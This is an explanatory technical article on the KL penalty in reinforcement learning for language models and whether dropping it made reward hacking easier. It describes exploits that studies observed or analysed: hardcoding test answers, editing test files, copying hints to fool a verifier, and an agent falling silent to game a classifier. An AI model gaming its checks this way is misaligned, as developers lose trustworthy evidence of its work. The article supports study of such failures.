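# Dropping the KL penalty in reasoning reinforcement learning, and whether it made reward hacking easier

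## What the KL penalty is and why it was there

A KL penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that penalizes the model for drifting from the version training started from. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty became routine between 2019 and 2022, when the reward in reinforcement learning usually came from a second neural network that imitated human judgments. In 2025 and 2026, many developers of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made the penalty very small or left it out. Their rewards came mostly from programs that check answers, which seemed much harder to fool than a neural network. That leaves open whether the penalty had also been discouraging models from earning reward without doing the task.

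### The training loop and the objective

A language model is first trained on a large body of text to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a distribution over responses for each prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy, written π.

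Lambert describes the training loop in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook. The policy, which is the model being trained, generates responses to a batch of prompts. A reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The updated policy then generates a new batch, and the loop repeats, often for thousands of rounds. At this stage the model isn't shown correct responses and learns only from the ones it produces.

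Beside the policy sits a frozen copy of the model, usually as it stood when this stage of training began. This is the reference policy, π_ref. It writes nothing. Its only job is to supply the probability that the starting model would have given to each response the current policy has just written. The objective is then to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

where x is a prompt, y a response sampled from π, r the reward and β the weight of the penalty. At β = 0 only the reward counts. The KL term is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's own responses, in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. Trainers estimate it by scoring the same sampled tokens under both models and subtracting the log-probabilities.

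Because the average is taken over the policy's own responses, the penalty falls on text that is likely under the policy but unlikely under the reference. The policy incurs a comparatively small penalty when it stops producing a response that was likely under the reference. Suppose a model must summarize a letter and has three possible responses, and a faulty reward model gives the worst one the highest score.

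| Response | Reward | Reference | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a dull summary | 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B: a good summary | 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| C: a string of cheerful words | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

Both policies move 0.50 of the probability away from A. Policy 1 gives it to B, and its KL is 0.89 ln(0.89/0.39) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.60), or about 0.56 nats. Policy 2 gives it to C, which the reference almost never wrote, and its KL is about 1.83. Without the penalty, policy 2 scores higher, 0.82 to 0.72. With β = 0.1, policy 1 scores higher, 0.67 to 0.64. With β = 0.01, policy 2 is ahead again, since the break-even point is near 0.08. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards and how rare the unwanted response was at the start.

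A policy that put all its probability on B would have a KL divergence of only 0.94 nats from the reference. The divergence in the opposite direction would be infinite, because it averages over the reference's responses and the policy would give some of them zero probability. The KL term also doesn't measure quality, so the penalty would have been the same if C had been a brilliant summary that the starting model rarely produced.

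### Why training from human feedback needed it

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains against the reward model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) applied this method to a version of GPT-2 and gave several reasons for the KL penalty. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs varied and within the range where the reward model is valid. In tasks where the human labelers judged only style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic.

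They also trained a model without the penalty, using a classifier of product reviews in place of the human judges to reward positive sentiment. The model continued quite different passages of fiction with the same words: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier scored this as 99.97% positive. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness only made the gibberish more varied, and its score stayed the same.

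The same problem occurred with real human comparisons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained policies on Reddit posts at a range of β values and asked labelers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. One heavily optimized policy summarized posts about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a wish to learn gymnastics as nearly identical complaints, full of "stubbornly postponees" and ending "pls halp", though each summary still conveyed the rough gist of its post.

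Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted a curve to this effect. They used a large "gold" reward model to stand in for human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are fitted constants. As d grows, the score rises, peaks and then falls. This suggests a KL budget, a distance beyond which more training does harm. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the budget should depend on the data used to train the reward model. It grows only with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, so each tenfold increase in comparisons adds the same small amount to the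 budget. The case for limiting drift is therefore as strong for learned reward models as it was in 2019.

It is less clear whether the penalty is the best way to impose that limit. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the value of β. The penalty worked like early stopping, so they set it to zero in all their other experiments, though they warned that the result could be sensitive to their settings. However, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3, reports that human ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. The two findings are compatible because, when the length of a run is fixed, a penalty that only works like early stopping can still determine whether the final model is good.

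The KL penalty only partly addressed another worry, that the model would lose skills during training. InstructGPT was trained with a KL penalty on every token but still got worse on public language benchmarks, so OpenAI mixed ordinary pretraining text into the updates. Even with both measures, a 1.3-billion-parameter model fell slightly below GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests when its training length was doubled.

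An accident at OpenAI shows that the penalty can keep a model's text fluent without stopping it from pursuing the wrong goal. Ziegler and colleagues describe a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. It also flipped the sign of the penalty, so training still pulled the model toward natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and with the reward reversed, the model learned overnight to write such text fluently from any opening.

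Some early work adjusted β during training. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β could end at quite different KL distances from the starting policy. For some experiments, they therefore set a target KL, such as 10 nats for the sentiment task, and used a controller that raised β by up to 2% per step when the KL was above the target and lowered it when the KL was below. According to Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, later practice went back to a small constant β or, in many reasoning recipes, dropped the penalty.

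### Verifiable rewards, GRPO and reward hacking

A verifiable reward is one that a program computes. For a mathematics problem, the program can compare the model's final answer with the known one. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives +1 for a match and −1 otherwise, and rewrote its problems to have whole-number answers so that the program would misread fewer answers. For a coding task, the program is usually a test suite. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

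The common algorithm for reasoning reinforcement learning is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains an additional large network to estimate the reward a response is likely to get, so that the optimizer can compare the actual reward with the expected one. GRPO replaces that network with a group of responses sampled from the same prompt. It computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. For example, if two of eight responses are correct, and the reward is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the average is 0.25. Each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct responses and lowers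 it in the wrong ones.

DeepSeek's original version of GRPO sampled 64 responses per question and kept a KL penalty with β = 0.04. The reward still came from a learned reward model, so GRPO inherited the penalty from RLHF, not from any need specific to answer checkers. PPO implementations subtract the penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO adds it directly to the loss. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that a penalty that accumulates over tokens may also discourage long responses, which reasoning training tends to produce.

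Reward hacking happens when training raises the reward through exploits, which are responses that score well without doing the intended task. *SuperHF* (2023) reports a clear case from training with a learned reward model and the KL coefficient β set to zero. When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, the model replied that the conversation could not continue because the content violated community standards. It gave the same or a similar reply to nearly every hostile test question and to some harmless ones.

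Verifiable rewards can be exploited in a different way. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts lists, and the test suite tries it on three lists. A function that recognizes those lists and returns stored answers passes every test without sorting anything. Reward models become less reliable as text becomes strange, but a test suite can pass incorrect code that looks ordinary. A policy may therefore learn such an exploit without moving far from the starting model, which weakens one of the original reasons for the penalty. Gao and colleagues note more generally that small, well-targeted changes can alter a policy's behavior substantially within a small KL budget.

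### Clipping is a different limit

PPO and GRPO also use clipping, which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty because both restrain how much the policy changes. Clipping compares each token's current probability with its probability under the policy that generated the batch. Once a favored token's probability has risen by a set fraction, commonly 20%, raising it further on that batch no longer improves the objective. *DAPO* gives the example of a token with probability 0.01, for which the threshold is 0.012.

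With the next batch, the comparison starts again from the new policy. If the token gained its full 20% each time, 25 batches would take it from 0.01 to about 0.95 without any step exceeding the limit. A penalty against a frozen reference would measure the whole change, by then about 4.6 nats each time the token appeared. A run can therefore stay within its clipping limits and still move arbitrarily far from the starting policy. In the runs of Gao and colleagues, which used PPO without a KL penalty, the KL from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, although they note that PPO's limits on each step made this growth much slower than it would otherwise have been. The KL does not always keep growing. Lambert shows a GRPO run at β = 0 on OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, in which the KL rose and then fluctuated over about a million episodes, though nothing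 in the objective kept it at that level.

In some setups, clipping barely acts. *DeepSeekMath*'s recipe made a single update per batch, so the policy being updated was still the one that had produced the samples. No probability had moved yet, and there was nothing to clip. According to Manning, the publisher of Lambert's textbook, the KL penalty therefore dominates in typical setups of this kind. Dropping it there takes away the main restraint on drift.

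The KL penalty is weaker if the reference policy is updated during training. Some recipes reset the reference, replacing the frozen copy with the current policy partway through training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes experiments that measured KL from the previous iteration's policy instead of the first policy, which in effect weakened the penalty at the same β.

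### Reach and reinforcement

Training can strengthen an exploit only after the model has sampled it. If all eight responses in a GRPO group fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient, apart from any penalty. Reach is whether an exploit ever gets sampled, which depends on how rare it is and how much a run samples. *DAPO* draws 16 responses to each of 512 prompts per round, so an exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per response would appear about once in 120 rounds. Drift can change those odds by making fairly common a response that the starting model would almost never have written. In the first batch, however, the policy and the reference are identical, so the penalty is zero whatever β is. An exploit that the starting model already produces occasionally is therefore within reach with or without a penalty.

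After that, training reinforces the exploit. A lone exploit among seven failures gets an advantage of about +2.6, more than either correct answer got in the earlier example, and in a group of 64 it would get about +7.9. GRPO reinforces rare successes most strongly, and the checker scores an exploit the same as a real success. A KL penalty directly opposes this reinforcement, since each increase in the exploit's probability adds to the KL.

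In one harmless case, reinforcement learning amplified a behavior that models had already learned in pretraining. *Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained small models on a mixture of mathematical datasets and then ran PPO. The models converged on the code-like answer format of one of those datasets, TinyGSM. Only a high KL coefficient (β) prevented this, and runs at β = 0.001 and β = 0 behaved much alike. A recipe with a tiny β may therefore differ little from one with no penalty. Each case of reward hacking needs evidence on whether the starting model could already produce the exploit, and whether the exploit spread faster or further without the penalty.

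## How much a penalty can hold back an exploit

For an ideal optimizer, whether a KL penalty stops an exploit can be calculated with one formula, using the penalty's strength (β), the exploit's extra reward and its starting probability. The results are very different for tasks the model can solve and tasks it can't, and real training departs from the formula in several ways.

### The best policy under the penalty

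Suppose training could set the probability of every response freely. For a single prompt, the policy that maximizes average reward minus β times the KL is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective. The objective becomes β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* ). The first term is the same for every policy. The KL is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best choice.

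The optimum therefore multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. In the letter-summarizing example, the optimum at β = 0.1 gives 84% of the probability to the good summary and 16% to the string of cheerful words. At β = 0.01, the cheerful words get nearly all of it.

### Tasks where only the exploit earns reward

Suppose the model can't solve a coding task, and only an exploit passes the tests. A response earns 1 if it passes and 0 otherwise. The reference policy produces the exploit once in a million responses. At the optimum, the reward multiplies the exploit's odds by e^(1/β).

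| β | Exploit's probability at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | practically 100% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% |
| 0.072 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.015% |

The crossover is at β = 0.072, where 1/β equals ln(10^6), or 13.8. The outcome changes quickly near this value, and halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 turns a rare exploit into a nearly universal one.

An exploit's rarity offers little protection because the crossover depends on it only logarithmically. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer, at one in a billion, the crossover would fall only to 0.048. At β = 0.001, a typical value in recent reasoning recipes that keep the penalty, an exploit's starting probability would have to be below about one in 10^434 for it to remain a minority of responses.

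If training raises an exploit's probability from one in a million to 90%, expected reward rises by 0.9 and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.9 ln(0.9/10^−6) + 0.1 ln(0.1), or about 12.1 nats. The KL penalty is β times that divergence. It is 0.012 at β = 0.001 and about 0.61 at β = 0.05, so in both cases the exploit still raises the objective. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 1.21, which is more than the reward gain.

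### Tasks with an honest solution

Suppose the model can also solve the task honestly, with a starting probability of 0.1 and the same reward of 1. The factor e^(1/β) then applies to both the exploit and the honest solution, so their ratio doesn't change. For any β above zero, the optimal policy produces one exploit for every 100,000 honest solutions, as the reference model does. As β approaches zero, accepted responses replace failures, and the exploit's probability rises only from one in a million to about one in 100,000.

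*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes reinforcement learning at this optimum as a filter that moves probability from rejected responses to accepted ones but keeps the accepted responses in the same proportions to each other. At exactly β = 0, the objective does not favor any mix of accepted responses. A policy that always uses an exploit gets the same score as one that always solves the task, so which one emerges depends on the details of training.

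The argument for a KL penalty is therefore strongest when tasks can be solved. Even a tiny β then makes the honest policy the best one, but the same β has almost no effect on an unsolvable task. The UK AI Security Institute's coding experiment is close to the second case because its tasks were nearly unsolvable.

The protection on solvable tasks relies on equal rewards, though, and can fail when the exploit scores higher. Suppose the reward is the fraction of tests passed, and the honest program passes 19 of 20 while the exploit passes all 20. This difference multiplies the odds of the exploit relative to the honest program by e^(0.05/β). At β = 0.05 that factor is 2.7, which hardly matters. At β = 0.001 it is e^50, which makes the exploit far more likely than the honest program. The two are equally likely at a β of about 0.004.

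All of this describes the optimum, and training may stop well short of it or end up somewhere else. The formula also doesn't give the time training would take to find an exploit that the model samples once in a million tries.

### What happens during training

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze the path of training instead of its endpoint. They divide responses into correct answers, exploits and rejected answers, and assume that the verifier (the program that checks answers) never rejects a correct one. They then follow idealized training, with exact gradients and no KL penalty. The exploits' share of accepted responses grows when

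q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² + (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) > 0

Here q is that share. The vectors s_H, s_G and s_N are the changes to the model's weights that most quickly raise the log-probability of exploits, correct answers and rejected answers, respectively.

Moya and colleagues call the term with q "hack bias". If exploits make up a third of the accepted responses, they supply a third of the push toward accepted responses. Hack bias is never negative, and for fixed vectors it grows as exploits become more common, so hacking can lead to more hacking.

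The other term, "leakage", is positive when an update that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors exploits over correct answers. For example, learning to read the test file before writing code might help a model write correct programs, but help it even more to copy the expected outputs. Leakage can also be negative, and if it is negative enough, the exploits' share shrinks.

In the simplest case, a model has one response of each kind and can adjust each one separately. The condition then depends only on which accepted response is more common, and that response gains on the other. An exploit with a probability of one in a million would become rarer relative to an honest solution with a probability of 0.1, even without a penalty. If the exploit ever became more common than the honest solution, it would gain on the honest solution instead.

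In simulations by Moya and colleagues, the trend in correctness depended on the initial share of exploits among accepted responses. Correctness improved when that share was 10%, improved and then declined at 30%, and declined throughout at 50%.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning but a correct ending, so the model could exploit the verifier by copying it. The model first learned from demonstrations, half of them correct answers and half exploits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. A filter that kept the demonstrated mix would have left about half of the accepted answers correct. The model was small and the task artificial, but the result shows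 how far real updates can depart from the ideal.

### Limiting the size of a change without choosing its direction

A KL penalty does impose one firm limit in this idealized setting. Moya and colleagues show that the KL never exceeds (1 − starting pass rate)/β if training starts at the reference and follows the exact gradient. This is because the objective never falls during training, so the penalty can't grow by more than the reward does, and the reward can't exceed 1.

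For a task that the model almost never passes, this limit allows 20 nats at β = 0.05 and 1,000 nats at β = 0.001. The one-in-a-million exploit needs fewer than 14. Moya and colleagues use the limit to show that the probability of exploits can change by at most the square root of half the KL. Once the KL reaches 2 nats, this bound equals 1 and rules nothing out. For an unsolvable task, the bound is informative only when β is above 0.5. If the model already passes 90% of the time, β only has to be above 0.05. The bound is cautious, since the exact optimum kept the exploit near 2% at β = 0.1.

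The limit applies to the size of the change, not its direction. Moya and colleagues prove that no correction computed only from the policy and the verifier's verdicts can guarantee fewer exploits without losing correct answers. They compare two situations with the same model, verifier and training samples. In one, some accepted answers are correct and the rest are exploits. In the other, those labels are swapped. The correction is the same in both because the training records are identical, so if it reduces exploits in one situation, it reduces correct answers in the other. The result covers the KL penalty and every other regularizer that uses no independent information about correctness.

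This is a strong result about guarantees, but it covers every possible labeling, including implausible ones. Developers usually know something about the reference policy. For example, a model trained on human code writes honest programs far more often than programs that tamper with their tests. A KL penalty uses this by holding the policy near the reference, which helps only if the reference favors honest answers. If exploits are already common in the reference, the penalty helps preserve them. Moya and colleagues accept that knowledge of the task can rule out some labelings, in which case their proof may no longer apply.

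Their own remedy is to add information. They checked whether accepted answers were actually correct and used the results to push training away from exploits. In the digit task, the model then answered 97.2% of test prompts correctly when they checked every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they checked a quarter.

### How an exploit spreads between prompts

The optimum is defined separately for each prompt, but a language model uses the same weights for all of them, so an update that makes an exploit more likely on one prompt can make it more likely on others. Li and colleagues studied this effect in a model small enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer.

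The model, a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, learned 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier always accepted the correct product and one chosen wrong answer, but the number of problems sharing the same wrong answer varied. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up about 13% of the probability the model gave to accepted answers. Afterward, their share was 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted for only one problem, and 16% when a single wrong answer was accepted for all 64.

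This happens because training subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward. On a problem where the verifier rejects a particular wrong answer, that answer scores below average, so the update lowers its probability. Because the problems share weights, the update also lowers its probability on other problems. Where the verifier accepts the answer, the update raises its probability, both on that problem and on others. Each problem's influence depends on how often the model gives the answer there. The effect disappeared when Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the network.

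Under simplifying assumptions, a wrong answer becomes more common when the fraction of problems on which it is accepted exceeds the model's average pass rate. As training raises the pass rate, this condition becomes harder to meet, so an exploit can spread early and become rarer later. Li and colleagues warn that this is only one of several effects of similar size.

The results also depended on the training setup. Ten runs at the main learning rate ended with between 2% and 56% of accepted probability on the wrong answer that worked on every problem. The contrast was sharper under GRPO, where the share of wrong answers fell by 10 percentage points when each wrong answer worked on one problem and rose by 66 points when one worked on all of them.

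Adding a KL penalty pulled the model back toward its starting mix of answers, which hurt accuracy when training alone would have removed the errors. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 kept the share of these answers at its starting level and cut accuracy from 98% to 82%.

Storing the expected outputs of one test suite in a program works on only one task, while editing the file that contains the tests may work on every task. Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of difference could explain why training amplified hacking in some earlier studies but not in others. They haven't tested this on large models. Their exploits were also identical strings that they had planted in the model, whereas a coding model could express one strategy in many different programs. If the effect does carry over, reinforcing an exploit on one task could also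 make it likely enough to be sampled on another, where its probability was originally one in a million. At a small β, the penalty would do little to counteract this.

### The same β in different code

The worked examples used rewards of 1 and 0, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which widens the gap between passing and failing from 1 to at least 2. The gap is smallest when half the group passes.

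Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out the optimum for GRPO without clipping. The exponent 1/β becomes 1/(β√(p(1−p)+ε)), where p is the pass rate in the previous round and ε is a small constant to prevent division by zero. The square root is never much above 1/2, so β acts as if it were at most about half its stated value. In the unsolvable example, β = 0.1 kept the exploit at 2%, but with GRPO's normalization the exploit ends at 99.8% or more.

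The penalty weakens further as training proceeds. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, note that a policy concentrated on one output has a small standard deviation, which reduces the penalty's effective weight.

Real runs can remain far from this optimum. Mroueh trained a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with β = 0.1, and its success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. Under the formula, the success rate would be close to 100% on nearly every question the model sometimes answered correctly before training. On questions it had never answered correctly, the success rate hardly changed, as the theory predicts.

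Response length can also weaken the penalty. A language model's KL over a whole response is the sum of its tokens' contributions. The objective multiplies that total by β, but many GRPO implementations average over tokens. An exploit that adds 13.8 nats of KL to a 1,000-token response then appears in the training logs as about 0.014 nats per token. If the code multiplies β by this average instead of the total, the penalty subtracted from the reward at β = 0.05 is 0.0007 instead of 0.69.

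The code also has to estimate the KL from samples, and an estimator that gives the right value can still produce the wrong gradient. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare common estimators by how strongly each one pushes down the probability of a sampled response. Let ρ be the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference's. The correct push for the penalty in the objective is log ρ. GRPO's estimator, k3, gives 1 − 1/ρ, which stays below 1 however common the response becomes. If an exploit has a probability of one in a million under the reference and one in ten under the policy, the correct push is 11.5 and GRPO's is just under 1.

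In the unsolvable example, with rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.1, the correct gradient stops raising the exploit's probability at about 2%. The k3 gradient stops at about 90%, almost regardless of how rare the exploit was at the start, or at about 99% if the rewards are also normalized. On average, the k3 gradient is that of the KL in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which grows when the policy stops producing responses that the reference often gave. So it mostly keeps the old failures from vanishing and does little to hold back the exploit.

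*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these choices by training models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. The results depended on the estimator and on whether the code put it in the reward or the loss. The table treats a whole response as a single choice.

| Estimator and place | Average push against a response | Result in the runs of Shah and colleagues |
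|---|---|---|
| k1 = log ρ, in the reward (usual in PPO) | log ρ, as intended | Stable |
| k1, in the loss | None | Unstable |
| k2 = ½(log ρ)², in the loss | log ρ, as intended | Not among the four they compared |
| k3 = 1/ρ − 1 + log ρ, in the reward | log ρ + 1/ρ | Collapsed |
| k3, in the loss (usual in GRPO) | 1 − 1/ρ | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, the penalty adds only noise at any value of β, because its average gradient is zero and doesn't depend on the reference. With k3 in the reward, a response that has become rarer than under the reference gets a large penalty, which makes it rarer still. In comparisons by Shah and colleagues, the version with the correct gradient gave better results on mathematics and other tasks. They measured accuracy and stability, so their runs don't show which version best prevents exploits.

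According to Lambert's lecture in the RLHF Book, the current open-instruct library applies a constant β of 0.05 in the loss. The same value could act quite differently if applied in the reward, so comparing recipes by β alone can be misleading.

### Wording and plans

*How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a question posted on LessWrong, asks whether modern training methods make extreme, unexpected solutions less likely because they limit changes in a model's probabilities over actions. A skeptical commenter argues that the KL penalty works mostly at the level of sentences, so it prevents gibberish but leaves long-term plans largely unconstrained. In the commenter's view, a model could still write "long beautiful paragraphs" that lead naturally to blatant reward hacking.

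The mathematics supports the reply's prediction more than its explanation. The KL includes both plan and wording, but a garbled style adds to it at every token, while an unusual plan adds to it mainly when the model chooses that plan. Suppose a garbled style adds 5 nats per token over 200 tokens, or 1,000 nats in total. At β = 0.001, the penalty is 1, which cancels the whole reward. Now suppose the model writes normal prose but decides near the beginning to special-case the tests, which the reference model would do once in a million times. That decision adds about 13.8 nats, and the remaining tokens add little because the reference would continue in much the same way after such an opening. The total penalty is about 0.014. A small β can therefore keep the text fluent while barely penalizing the plan, but a β above 0.072, correctly implemented, would restrain the plan too.

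An experiment in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) produced this pattern. The researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base version of Mixtral, a language model not trained with reinforcement learning, played the student and also served as the reference policy. The agent earned reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive. The researchers gave the agent a hard KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, instead of using a fixed β.

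With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. Once both sides were silent, the reference model also predicted silence, so further silence added very little. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent fell silent only some of the time. In longer conversations, empty replies were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the untrained model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

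Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total KL instead of KL per token. They say they used a budget because, with an ordinary fixed penalty, the agent either found a strategy whose rewards far outweighed the penalty or faced a penalty so strong that it never learned anything.

The experiment also casts doubt on the reference policy. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behavior that has a probability of about one in 22,000 under that policy. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. The base model was apparently more likely to produce this simple but odd behavior than the people it imitated, and reinforcement learning found it.

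Their theory extends the concern to much more capable agents. An ideal imitator has seen people act only in familiar situations. When something unprecedented happens, it can't rule out that people would start to behave differently, and it gives meaningful probability to simple alternatives, such as maximizing the reward from then on. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent can switch to nearly optimal reward-seeking after such an event, with a KL divergence from the imitator that depends on how simply one can describe the event and the reward. This divergence doesn't depend on how long the agent goes on acting, or on whether the people it imitates would ever behave that way. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly, since simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

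The proof concerns an idealized imitator that no computer could run. The experiment supports only part of the argument, because silence happened to be both simple and rewarding, while the theory requires reward-seeking itself to be simple. Cohen and colleagues still regard KL as a better constraint than total variation, another measure of distance between distributions, because a finite KL rules out anything the reference policy would never do. They propose a more cautious reference that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the trusted people, and asks for help when those models disagree. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build one.

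## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and prolonged training: a weak penalty with a moving reference

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, one of the first openly documented reasoning models, was trained with a KL penalty, although many people believe it wasn't. DeepSeek calls its method "pure" reinforcement learning because it skipped supervised fine-tuning, the usual stage in which a model first imitates written solutions. The KL penalty had a small coefficient and a reference policy that changed during training.

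### R1-Zero's settings

Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. The current version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives β as 0.001. The run lasted 10,400 steps, and DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. Each step used 16 responses to each of 32 questions. DeepSeek generated responses in batches large enough for 16 steps, so each reference lasted for 25 batches. DeepSeek says it reset the reference because a reasoning model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and it wanted to give the model room to explore while keeping training stable.

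The reward was the equally weighted sum of a verifiable accuracy reward and a format reward, which required the model to put its reasoning between designated tags. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had seen them exploited during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining them would also have required computing power and complicated the process.

DeepSeek's experience with R1, the model it released for general use, supports the first reason. When DeepSeek trained against a learned model of helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek responded by using preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, and apparently did not change β.

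The penalty in R1-Zero could hardly have held back an exploit of the answer checker either. DeepSeek used the k3 estimator in the loss, so the penalty's push against any response was always below β, which was 0.001. A lone success among 16 responses gets an advantage of about +3.9, which is thousands of times larger. Clipping was also loose, at least in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, where a token could become 11 times as likely before clipping applied. DeepSeek found that tighter clipping removed the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance.

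### What resetting the reference does

A reset sets the measured drift back to zero. The penalty then discourages movement away from the new reference, and the objective no longer measures distance from the original model. If an exploit has become common by the time of a reset, it is part of the new reference, and the penalty helps preserve it.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out what repeated resets do to the best possible policy. If the optimum of one stage becomes the reference for the next, the factor exp(r(y)/β) applies again. After i stages, the result is

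π_i(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( i · r(y)/β )

where π_ref is the original model. This is also the optimum of a single stage with a coefficient of β/i. For example, take the earlier unsolvable coding task, with its one-in-a-million exploit, and set β to 0.2.

| Completed stages | Equivalent β in one stage | Exploit's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.015% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.067 | 77% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 99.8% |

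A penalty strong enough to suppress the exploit in the first stage therefore gives way by the third, although β never changes.

R1-Zero's 10,400 steps make 26 stages of 400, which would reduce its β from 0.001 to an equivalent of about 0.00004. This makes little difference for this exploit, since β = 0.001 already allows it. Resets matter more when the exploit scores only slightly higher than an honest solution. If the honest solution starts out 100,000 times as common, the exploit needs a reward advantage of about 0.012 to become equally common at β = 0.001, but an advantage of less than 0.0005 is enough at β = 0.00004.

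The calculation assumes that every stage reaches its optimum before the next reset, and R1-Zero's stages clearly didn't. At the optimum for β = 0.001, the model would already correctly answer nearly every question that it had sometimes got right before. Instead, its accuracy on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark rose from about 55% to 90% over the whole run. Performance also jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length. The figure of 0.00004 would therefore apply only if all 26 stages had reached their optimum. During the run, the coefficient stayed at 0.001, and the penalty compared the policy with a version of itself at most 400 steps old.

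Ackermann and colleagues also checked the result on a one-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts. They compared β = 0.3, with a reset every 200 steps, against β = 0.06 without resets. After 1,200 steps, the two runs earned similar scores from the reward model, as the formula predicts. But a stronger model, used as a proxy for true quality, rated the run with resets higher. The formula therefore doesn't capture differences in quality between policies that earn similar training rewards.

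### Mixed languages and what they cost to remove

R1-Zero drifted most visibly in its written reasoning, which was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, the two main languages of its pretraining data. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models mix languages more on harder tasks. They do so mostly in their reasoning and tend to keep the final answer in the language of the question. This makes sense if the reward depends on the answer and does not constrain the reasoning.

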